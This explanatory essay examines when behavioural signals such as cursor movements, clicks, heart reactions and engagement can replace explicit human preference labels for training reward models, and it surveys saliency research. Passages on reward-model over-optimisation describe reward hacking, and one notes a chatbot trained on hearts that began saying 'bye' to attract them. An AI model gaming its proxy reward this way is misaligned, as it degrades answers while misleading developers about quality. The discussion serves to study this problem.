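# Crowd-sourced behavioural signals as substitutes for human feedback labels: when they are valid

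## Behavioural signals and the human judgements they replace

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements. A person marks the better of two chatbot answers, or rates a search result, and a model learns to predict that judgement. These labels cost money, so developers also train on what users do without being asked for an opinion, such as clicking, moving the cursor, pausing or typing another message. The research literature mostly calls these signals implicit feedback. Some of them match human judgement well enough to train on, but others mostly reflect the layout of the page, and it usually takes an experiment to tell which.

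A single session can produce both behavioural signals and human judgements. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the side-by-side version of the task, each worker chose a topic, asked a pair of chatbots at least three questions and read the two answers next to each other. The worker had to say which answer was better before asking the next question. Meanwhile, the website logged the cursor position about every tenth of a second, along with a webcam estimate of where the worker was looking. Each pair of answers therefore came with a stated preference and a record of the cursor and eye movements that preceded it. If developers could infer the preference from that record, they would not need to ask for it.

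### From a comparison to a trained model

A stated preference holds very little information: A or B. To get from a pile of such choices to a better chatbot, developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

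The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores it gives A a 50 per cent chance of winning, with a lead of 1 it gives 73 per cent, and with a lead of 2, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real choice. If A leads by 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the worker picked A and about 2.13 if the worker picked B, so a confident wrong prediction changes the model much more than a confident correct one. Raters can also declare a tie, which *RENEW* (2026) records as 0.5 when applying the same formula to learned simulations of an environment.

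Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to further train a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score higher. Lambert considers RLHF most useful for goals that are hard to write down, such as tone, format and other subtle preferences. For problems with checkable answers, a separate technique rewards correctness directly.

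Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as more stable than RLHF and less computationally demanding, with comparable results.

Neither method depends on where the choice came from. "A beat B" can mean that a worker ticked A or that the cursor rested longer on A. The training code is the same in both cases, but the errors differ. Suppose the proxy names the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, purely at random, on pairs where everyone prefers A. A wins 70 per cent of the time in the training data, so the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 higher than B (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3). This gap is too small, but the order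 is right, and more data makes it more certain. Now suppose the cursor rests longer on long answers whatever their quality. The reward model learns to score length, and more data reinforces the mistake. Such systematic errors are the main worry with behavioural proxies.

### Target, explicit label and proxy

The target is the quality the developer wants training to improve, for example how well a chatbot's answers inform people. Nobody can record the target directly, so developers measure it through explicit labels or behavioural proxies. An explicit label is a rating, comparison or annotation that a person gives on request. A behavioural proxy is a recorded action used in place of a judgement the person wasn't asked to make. Researchers check a proxy by comparing it with a reference label, which is usually an explicit label for the same item and sometimes an instrument reading, such as eye-tracking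 data.

The reference label can also fail to measure what it is meant to. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", which applies even to rewards from careful, deliberate comparisons. In Chang and colleagues' sessions, workers read about topics they had probably heard of but did not know well, and the chatbots seldom made errors that such a reader could spot. The workers' choices are decent evidence of which answer a newcomer liked better, but poor evidence of which one was accurate. A cursor log that matched every choice would be equally poor evidence of accuracy.

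The line between explicit labels and proxies is not always clear. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* defines explicit feedback as what users provide on purpose to improve the system, and implicit feedback as what the system gathers from their actions. Pressing a thumbs-up button under an answer counts as explicit, since the button is there to collect ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message as an implicit signal, although the user has to press and hold the message and pick the heart deliberately. This classification makes sense if it depends on what the user meant, because people often add a heart to end a chat on a warm note and are not necessarily rating the answer.

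### What the person was doing at the time

The same action can mean different things depending on why the person was at the screen. Crowd workers are paid by the task, so they gain from finishing fast. The rules of the job also affect their behaviour. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation step, so any measure of total time has a minimum. One large advantage of paid labelling is that workers also give explicit labels, so researchers can check the logged behaviour against them item by item.

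Players of labelling games act instead to score points, so the quality of their labels depends on how well the scoring rewards accuracy. If two players earn points only when they independently type the same word for a picture, that word is probably a fair description. But players will also drift towards short, obvious words, because those match more often.

People who use a product for their own purposes want the code to run or the recipe to work. Their questions are real, and nobody is paying them to look attentive. But they have no obligation to the developer, so they leave when they get what they need or when they give up, and the log may look the same in both cases. Developers most want a proxy to work in this setting, but they also have the fewest explicit labels here to check it against.

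### Why developers want proxies

Cost is an obvious reason to replace explicit labels with behavioural signals, and the price of a label varies widely with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers judged 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for $416, or about 8 cents a comment. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, an annotated pair of answers cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on that project for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the price of commissioning a preference comparison at $1.30 to $1.55. Long answers explain some of the spread. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to make a simple A-or-B choice between two long answers to a hard question. At the £9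 an hour that the TikTok annotators earned, that is about $1.40 in wages.

A developer who only wants to save money, however, has alternatives that need no behavioural data. *Human or Synthetic?* gives a price of one to two cents for a fully synthetic pair, where one model writes the conversations and another judges them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the whole pool of 25,974 TikTok comments for $28. Explicit labels can also get cheaper. When the annotators in the text-spans study also marked the passages they disliked, they took only 9 per cent longer, and the researchers got about ten training pairs from each comparison instead of one.

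A deployed product logs more data than any annotation team can produce, but quantity alone may not help much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the starting set gave almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs kept helping. Those were preference pairs rather than clicks, but raw click logs are also uncurated, so they may have the same problem.

The better argument for behavioural signals is that they teach the model the preferences of the people who use it. Hired annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote. Han and colleagues object that this trains a model to satisfy the annotators, while its users have their own goals, contexts and values. They suggest that a developer could instead record ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. A synthetic judge supplies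 none of these. Han and colleagues call the heart reactions they use practical proxies rather than true satisfaction.

### How rarely users rate anything

Many products have buttons for rating answers, but few users press them. Wang and colleagues put the share at 1 to 3 per cent in *DRIFT*, and Chang and colleagues repeat that figure, but it is uncertain. *DRIFT* took it from a May 2024 blog post on the website of Nebuly, which sells tools for collecting and analysing feedback on chatbots and so benefits if the buttons seem inadequate. Nine months later the company was using a different figure, "less than 1%", according to AI Accelerator Institute's listing for a talk by a Nebuly employee, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025).

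*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) is a much better source for a counted figure. It covers nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, for a random sample of 372 developers who used it regularly. The developers held about 6,300 conversations with some 36,000 turns. They left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6 per cent), spread over about 120 conversations (2 per cent).

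Neither percentage is a share of users. The 120 conversations could have come from as many as 120 different people, so up to a third of the developers may have pressed a button at least once. The Google finding that 2 per cent of conversations contain some feedback therefore does not confirm the Nebuly claim that 1 to 3 per cent of users give feedback.

Explicit feedback is not always scarce. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven participants tried out an AI tool for analysing genetic data and sent in 96 feedback reports for 111 conversations. The participant with the lowest rate sent six reports for nine conversations. But the study was small, and its participants gave feedback on each analysis they completed, which is very different from asking a developer for feedback in the middle of fixing a bug. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate at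 Google to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Prompting users more often has a drawback, because asking for feedback can be disruptive. Liu, Zhang and Choi make this point in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and turn to conversation logs for that reason.

Wang and colleagues also say that the few people who leave ratings often hold extreme opinions, for or against, but provide no measurements to support this. If they are right, the ratings suffer from selection bias, a distortion that arises when some people or items leave a signal more often than others for reasons unrelated to the target.

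Behavioural proxies only partly solve this problem. Nam and colleagues found identifiable positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent of developers' turns, more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings. But about a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so there was no later message to analyse. Some proxies are also scarcer than ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand.

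Anyone who proposes to train on behaviour has to state what action was recorded, what target it stands for, how the link between them was tested, and where that link failed. For the cursor log at the start, the action is the pointer's position, recorded ten times a second. The target is harder to state, because the answer a worker preferred may not be the better answer. The worker's own choice provides a test of whether the log reflects their preference. The link might fail for long answers, which overflowed their text box, because a worker who wanted to read to the end had to move the cursor over the answer to scroll, whether or not it was any good.

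## How researchers test whether a signal measures what it should

Researchers check a behavioural proxy in four main ways. An agreement test compares the proxy with a reference label on the same items. A manipulation test varies something irrelevant to the target, such as the position of an answer on the page, and checks whether the proxy changes. A substitution test trains one model on the proxy and another on explicit labels, then scores both models against the reference labels. A live test assigns users at random to different versions of a product and measures how outcomes differ between them. These tests detect different faults, so a proxy can pass one and fail another.

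### Agreement tests

Agreement tests are the easiest to run because they need no new chatbot and no live users. With Chang and colleagues' data, a researcher would predict each worker's choice from the cursor log and count how often the prediction was right. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the predictions have to be more accurate than that. They should also be more accurate than simple rules that ignore behaviour, such as "pick the longer answer". If the cursor model and the length rule are both right 65 per cent of the time, the cursor data may be adding nothing.

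Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the reference label might be the noisy one. Statisticians describe this noise with reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing with the same method. A reliability of 1 means that repeats match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation, r, towards zero, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without the noise:

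true r = observed r / √(reliability of proxy × reliability of label)

Suppose reading time correlates 0.40 with quality ratings, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for reading time and 0.6 for the ratings. With measures this noisy, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only about 0.55, the square root of 0.5 × 0.6. Dividing 0.40 by 0.55 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.73, so the observed 0.40 understates the relationship.

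The correction is easy to misuse. It estimates how well the proxy would match the label if researchers could average both over a huge number of repeats, but the developer has to train on the noisy signals available. It also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a distracted worker leaves an odd cursor trace and makes a careless choice on the same pair, the formula can overstate the true relationship. The formula also doesn't correct for consistent bias, because reliability only means repeatability. For example, a cursor that always rests longer on long answers gives a highly reliable signal that is still biased by length.

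### Random and systematic error

The proxy in the earlier example picks the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, at random. If nine people independently leave a signal on the same pair of answers, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time; with 25 people, this falls to less than 2 per cent. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so a developer can't take a vote on each pair, but training a reward model on many similar pairs has a similar effect.

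Collecting more signals does not correct a proxy that always favours the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better in 20 per cent of pairs, the proxy is wrong on those pairs however many signals researchers collect.

On single signals, the length-driven proxy agrees with the reference label 80 per cent of the time and the one with random errors only 70 per cent. A developer who looked only at agreement rates would wrongly choose the length-driven proxy, whose errors more data can't fix. It is much more useful to sort the disagreements and check whether they are concentrated in a particular kind of item.

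Experiments suggest that reward models can still learn from labels with a lot of random error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one. They then added noise that changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The gains from training still grew with the amount of data and followed much the same kind of curve, although the fit was slightly looser. However, the noise was fairly mild because they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which mostly flips pairs that are nearly tied. A proxy that mislabels pairs with a clear winner would do more damage, and the experiment did not include systematic errors.

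Missing signals can also produce systematic error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider users who copy a chatbot's answers. In their model, users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy it. People often copy a factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose users like 60 per cent of answers of both kinds, and copy 50 per cent of the factual answers they like but only 5 per cent of the small talk they like. The copy rates are then 30 per cent and 3 per cent. A model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will wrongly predict that users dislike small talk.

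The researchers propose training a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to get a reaction, and using it to work out how often users approve of an answer without reacting. This method recovered the true preferences better than rival methods, but the test used behaviour the researchers had simulated from explicit labels. Real users may not follow the two-part rule, since people also copy bad answers to complain about them.

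### Manipulation tests

An agreement test can't show why a proxy and a label match. A worker's cursor might linger on an answer because the worker likes it, or because it is on the left, where the better answers happened to be. Researchers can separate these explanations by swapping the sides at random. If the cursor still lingers on the left, position drives the signal. Search engines are a well-known example, since people click the top result partly because it is at the top.

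Random assignment makes a manipulation test strong evidence about the feature that changed. The test also measures the size of the bias, which a developer may be able to subtract. But it covers only the features that researchers think to change. A proxy unaffected by position could still depend on length, font size or the time of day.

Passing a test that changes only the layout is weak evidence that a proxy is valid, because a constant or random signal would also pass. Researchers therefore also need to keep the layout fixed and make one answer worse, for example by inserting a factual error. If readers behave exactly as before, the proxy can't be measuring accuracy.

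### Substitution tests

Some flaws in a proxy disappear in training and others get worse, so a substitution test measures their effect on the trained model directly. The researcher trains one copy of a model on behavioural signals and another on explicit labels, then scores both on reference labels that neither has seen.

The result of comparing clicks with human ratings depends on how much of each is used. Using equal numbers of examples tests whether a click is as useful as a rating, while spending equal budgets tests which signal is more useful per dollar. Clicks can do worse in the first test and better in the second because a product can log them for almost nothing.

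Substitution tests on small datasets can also end in a meaningless tie. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Two models trained on 1,000 examples each might therefore score the same because neither has learned much. Training a third model on shuffled labels would reveal this, since it would score about as well as the other two.

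The comparison can also be biased against the proxy. If the same annotators supply the training labels and the test labels, the model trained on explicit labels scores higher for learning their quirks. Using separate annotators for the test set reduces this problem but doesn't remove the effect of quirks that most annotators share.

### Why agreement on old outputs is not enough

These checks typically use existing outputs. Training on the proxy then shifts the outputs toward whatever it rewards, so a proxy that worked well before training can stop working afterwards.

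A simple model shows how. Let

proxy = quality + style

where style stands for everything that moves the proxy without making the answer better, such as length or flattery. Assume that quality and style are independent and follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues give the general result: when an answer scores above average on the proxy, the share of that lead which comes from quality is, on average,

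variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of style)

If quality and style have the same spread, the share is 1/(1 + 1), or half, so an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is expected to be one point above average in quality.

If training lets the model vary its style more, so that the spread of style is three times the spread of quality, the share falls to 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, because variance is the square of spread. The same two-point lead now contains only 0.2 points of quality. The proxy picked the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time on the old answers, but does so only about 60 per cent of the time on the new ones. This drop comes entirely from the change in the answers, since users still react to quality and style as they did before.

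In this model, a higher proxy score still means higher quality on average, however small the gain. In real training, quality can fall as the proxy score rises, which is called over-optimisation. To measure it, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. True quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

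One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimisation. True quality followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true quality. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond d = α/β, the answers are worse than before optimisation.

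Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so well past the point where it helps. An agreement test on old outputs can therefore provide some information about α but very little about β. To learn about β, a developer has to train against the proxy and collect fresh reference labels on the new outputs at several points during training.

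More data postpones the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted Kullback-Leibler divergence. When log M is the smaller of the two, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The exact curve is less certain than the slow growth, since a plain logarithm fitted their smallest models almost as well. Such slow growth weakens the argument that the volume of behavioural logs makes up for their lower quality. In both studies, though, another model's score stood in for "true" quality, and nobody has yet shown that the same curves hold for people.

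### Live tests and the surrogate criterion

A live test measures how real users respond to a model after training, which the other tests do not. Because users are randomly assigned, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the model. But most live tests only measure more behaviour. If a developer trains a model on heart reactions and the new version gets more hearts, the training succeeded in increasing hearts, but that is little evidence that the answers improved. Han and colleagues' chatbot started saying "bye" more often after training on hearts. A live test needs an outcome other than the proxy, such as a survey of a random sample of users or expert ratings of a sample of chats.

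Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers would like to use a faster measure, called a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, quotes a strict definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Under this definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To meet it, the surrogate has to capture all of the treatment's effect on that outcome.

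For a chatbot, this means that the effect of a change on the target must pass wholly through the proxy. In symbols:

P(target | proxy, version) = P(target | proxy)

Once you know how many hearts an answer got, knowing which version of the chatbot wrote it should not help you predict its quality. This rule fails if the new version says "bye" and this attracts hearts without improving the answers, because its answers with a heart are then worse on average than the old version's. The rule also fails if the new version makes more factual errors that users don't notice, because quality drops while the number of hearts stays the same.

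Random assignment alone doesn't guarantee the criterion. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) states that the criterion holds if the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome and no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome, or both surrogate and outcome. Randomising users to versions rules out hidden factors behind the treatment, but not those behind the surrogate. For example, people with a free evening may chat for longer and also come away happier, without the longer chat making them happy.

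In the worst case, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can happen even in randomised trials.

Few proxies will meet Prentice's standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "very high, and probably unrealistic". It is still useful because applying it requires developers to list the ways a particular change could affect the proxy without affecting the target, or the reverse. Whether a proxy is valid depends on the change being tested. Reading time, for example, might be a fair proxy when two versions differ in accuracy but useless when they differ in length.

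### When the reference label is wrong

Every test so far except the manipulation test relies on a reference label. But in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many explicit labels don't express a preference at all.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, where the person has no view but must answer anyway. At the other end are genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same when the question is repeated later or reworded. Between them are constructed preferences, which carry some information, but the person forms them on the spot from whatever comes to mind and might answer differently tomorrow. They put measurement artefacts, such as responses from an annotator who misunderstood the task, in a separate category.

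Their diagnostics include repeating an item after a delay, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and checking whether a person's answers to related items fit together. Rewording and reordering are manipulation tests applied to the explicit label. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget and also provides the reliability figure used in the correction formula. None of these checks will detect that two annotators consistently interpret "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive".

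Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A reward model could probably learn little from such scores. These cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They estimated the rate at 20 per cent across 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM, but at 55 per cent in a robustness check with nearly 44,000 pairs.

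In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests treated as equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample, and only one researcher judged whether the requests were equivalent.

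In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If both findings hold, inconsistent annotators bias the labels towards lower harm ratings, and adding more annotators of the same kind won't remove that bias.

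The 18.6 per cent figure calls for caution, though. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. Compared with the full pool, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only consistent annotators voted, and on 11 when only inconsistent ones did. Removing either half of the annotators therefore changed some verdicts, which suggests that many of these prompts were close calls.

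The inconsistency measure is also questionable because it uses a person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, rather than answers to repeated questions. It divides the variance of those ratings by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will get a higher score than someone who gives them all 95. Filtering on this score may therefore remove some of the more discerning annotators along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

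Given the repeated-item results, a failed agreement test may reflect inconsistent human ratings rather than an invalid proxy. If the same person scores the same reply at 10 and then at 100, a behavioural proxy can't match both scores, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the proxy is valid.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Behaviour and explicit labels sometimes disagree because they capture different things. Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe their February 2023 audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, for which they recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would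 have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than an unranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. The algorithm was therefore a clear success by time spent, even though users barely preferred its choices overall.

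The audit compares two feeds but does not match each person's rating of a tweet with whether that person clicked on it, so it can't show how often clicks and ratings conflict for the same post. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each feed was a single snapshot.

Survey answers are also an imperfect measure, so when engagement differs from them, the error is not necessarily in engagement. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less abuse of the reader's own side. Abuse of the other side stayed at about the same level. People may well want such a feed on reflection, but if a developer's target is better public debate, neither engagement nor survey answers would measure it.

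Engagement also combines actions that mean different things. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of the same platform, by then renamed X, in autumn 2024. They asked the users about their personal values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values that the algorithm amplified had a weak negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

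The users' likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The correlations are based on only 961 actions by 149 people, and only a small fraction of those actions were replies.

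## Mouse movements and clicks as labels of visual attention

Most of the reference labels so far have been opinions, which can change from day to day. Research on visual attention offers a cleaner test of a behavioural proxy because its reference label is an instrument reading. An eye tracker records where people look in a picture, using a camera and usually an infrared light. The proxy is people's mouse movements and clicks.

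People see fine detail only in a patch one or two degrees wide at the centre of their view, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. To take in a picture, they rest their eyes on one spot and then jump to another, typically about three times a second. Researchers call these rests fixations. Blurring together the fixations of several viewers gives a heat map of where people looked most. A saliency model is a program that predicts this map from the picture alone, which helps with tasks such as cropping photographs automatically.

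### Replacing the eye tracker with a mouse

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *SALICON*, put the price of a laboratory eye tracker at $30,000 to $80,000. Viewers also had to come to the laboratory and sit still, so most eye-tracking collections had hundreds of pictures and tens of viewers. The largest the researchers knew of had 6,270 pictures but only five viewers.

A mouse is cheap, but people looking at a photograph have no reason to move it. Jiang and colleagues gave them one by blurring the picture everywhere except around the cursor. The sharpness of any point depends on θ, its distance from the cursor in degrees of visual angle:

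relative resolution = 2.5 / (2.5 + θ)

Each picture had full resolution at the cursor, half resolution 2.5 degrees away and a quarter 7.5 degrees away, which roughly imitated human vision. Participants saw each picture for five seconds and were told only to move the cursor anywhere they wanted to look.

The online version ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk and covered 10,000 everyday photographs, with 60 viewers for each. Every batch of 40 pictures included four from OSIE, a set of 700 with existing eye-tracking data, so the researchers could check workers against real fixations. To make the maps, they dropped the faster half of each person's cursor samples, because the mouse was probably travelling between points of interest at those moments, and blurred the rest together.

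They scored the maps with shuffled AUC, which is the probability that a map gives a higher value to a spot where someone looked in its own picture than to a spot where someone looked in a different picture. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison spots come from other pictures because people tend to look near the middle of any picture. This way, a map that only highlighted the middle would score about 0.5.

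On the OSIE pictures, the mouse maps predicted eye fixations with a score of about 0.86, whether participants were in a laboratory or on Mechanical Turk. Maps made from other viewers' fixations scored about 0.89, and the saliency models of the time scored well below both. The mouse maps matched fixations less closely on complex scenes, but eye-tracked viewers also agreed less with each other on those scenes. The mouse maps tended to miss small or distant text, probably because people have little reason to read text that is blurred.

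Xu, Ehinger and colleagues (2015), in *TurkerGaze*, doubted that SALICON's processed mouse samples matched real fixations. They estimated that SALICON's filter could leave up to 100 "fixations" a second, whereas eyes make about three. This matters little for a heat map, which ignores timing, but it means the data can't be used to study the order in which people look at things.

### Clicks instead of movements

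If researchers record clicks, they don't have to guess when a moving cursor has come to rest. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) blurred the whole picture evenly and revealed a small disc of it at each click. People clicked on photographs about 1.3 times a second, less than half the rate of fixations, so the researchers gave them ten seconds per picture, compared with the three that eye-tracked viewers had needed.

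Kim and colleagues measured how much of the eye-tracking data the clicks could account for. They rescaled each click map so that its average value was zero, then took its mean value at the spots where people had looked. They divided that mean by the score that a map of other viewers' fixations gets when calculated the same way. A result of 100 per cent would mean that clicks predict a person's fixations as well as other people's fixations do.

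With 10 to 12 participants, clicks reached 78 per cent on photographs and about 90 per cent on charts and infographics. The two results are not strictly comparable, because participants also had to describe the charts in writing. On web pages, the figure ranged from 65 to 79 per cent, depending on disc size, viewing time and task.

Adding participants made little difference on photographs. With 54 people, clicks accounted for 80 per cent, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 82 per cent. The remaining gap therefore looks like systematic error. Part of it arises because viewers tend to look back at the middle of a picture, a tendency that did not appear in the clicks. Kim and colleagues also point out that people decide where to click, whereas some eye movements are unconscious.

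On the same photographs, SALICON's moving cursor did no better than clicking. SALICON needed more than 30 online participants to match 12 people clicking, although the difference between the methods was not statistically significant when both had 12 participants.

In a BubbleView test on one set of 51 charts, increasing the radius of the disc from 16 to 32 pixels cut the average number of clicks from 103 to 65, but the click maps matched the fixation maps equally well. The distribution of clicks over the picture was fairly stable, but their number depended on the disc size, so a developer who used the number of clicks to measure interest would have been misled.

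The blur had a larger effect on where participants clicked. Kim and colleagues compared clicks on 51 posters and other graphic designs with explicit labels from an earlier study, in which 35 crowd workers had marked the parts they considered important. The two methods' importance scores for each element had an average correlation of 0.66. In one design, participants did not click on a picture of an eye because they could already recognise it through the blur. In another, they missed a note that had faded into the background. An element without clicks may therefore be unimportant, recognisable through the blur, or hidden by it.

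### Alternatives that leave the picture sharp

Webcams can track eyes without blurring the picture. Xu and colleagues built a tracker that ran in a web browser and turned its calibration into games based on Angry Birds and Whac-A-Mole. Workers looked at birds or mallets as they appeared, which gave the program examples of how each person's eyes looked when directed at different parts of the screen. The researchers collected data on 20,608 pictures, with an average of three viewers each, at about two cents per picture viewed.

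In a laboratory check, the webcam's average error was 1.32 degrees while people looked freely at photographs. That is accurate enough to tell which large object someone is looking at, but often not which word they are reading. The check had only three participants, one of them an author, and they used a headrest. Workers at home had no headrest, and head movement was the main cause of failure. Chang and colleagues' recordings of people reading chatbot answers have a similar problem, because they also use webcams to track gaze.

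Researchers can also ask people where they were looking. *TurkEyes* (Newman, McNamara and colleagues, 2020) describes CodeCharts, a method that replaces a picture with a grid of three-character codes. Participants type the code they saw first, which gives the position of their gaze when the picture vanished. Showing the grid for 400 milliseconds worked better than 750, presumably because people had less time to look around. At 300 milliseconds, they often failed to report a valid code. The method leaves the picture undistorted, but each viewing provides only one point, while a cursor log provides a whole path.

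### Mouse users and eye-tracked viewers on the same pictures

*Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested mouse tracking more thoroughly, again using the 700 OSIE pictures. These had eye-tracking data from 15 people and SALICON-style mouse data from at least 86 crowd workers.

Tavakoli and colleagues first compared each participant with everyone else who had used the same device. Eye-tracked viewers predicted each other with a shuffled AUC of 0.76, and mouse users with 0.61. Jiang and colleagues' paper reports about 0.89 for the same eye-tracking data, presumably because the two teams calculated the measure differently, so scores can't be compared between the papers. But the gap within Tavakoli and colleagues' study is large enough to show that a single person's mouse movements are a much noisier signal than a single person's gaze.

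Noise of this kind would matter less if it averaged out over many people. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore combined data from increasing numbers of mouse users and checked how well the resulting map predicted the eye-tracking data. The map improved little after 40 or 50 people, and even data from 90 mouse users did not match data from 15 eye-tracked viewers.

The second part of that finding is weaker than it seems, because OSIE has only 15 eye-tracked viewers and the researchers scored those viewers' combined map against the same viewers' data. No other group could have matched that score, even another 15 people with eye trackers. The levelling-off does not depend on this comparison, so it is better evidence of a systematic difference. It also fits the ceiling that Kim and colleagues found with clicks, which they measured against held-out viewers.

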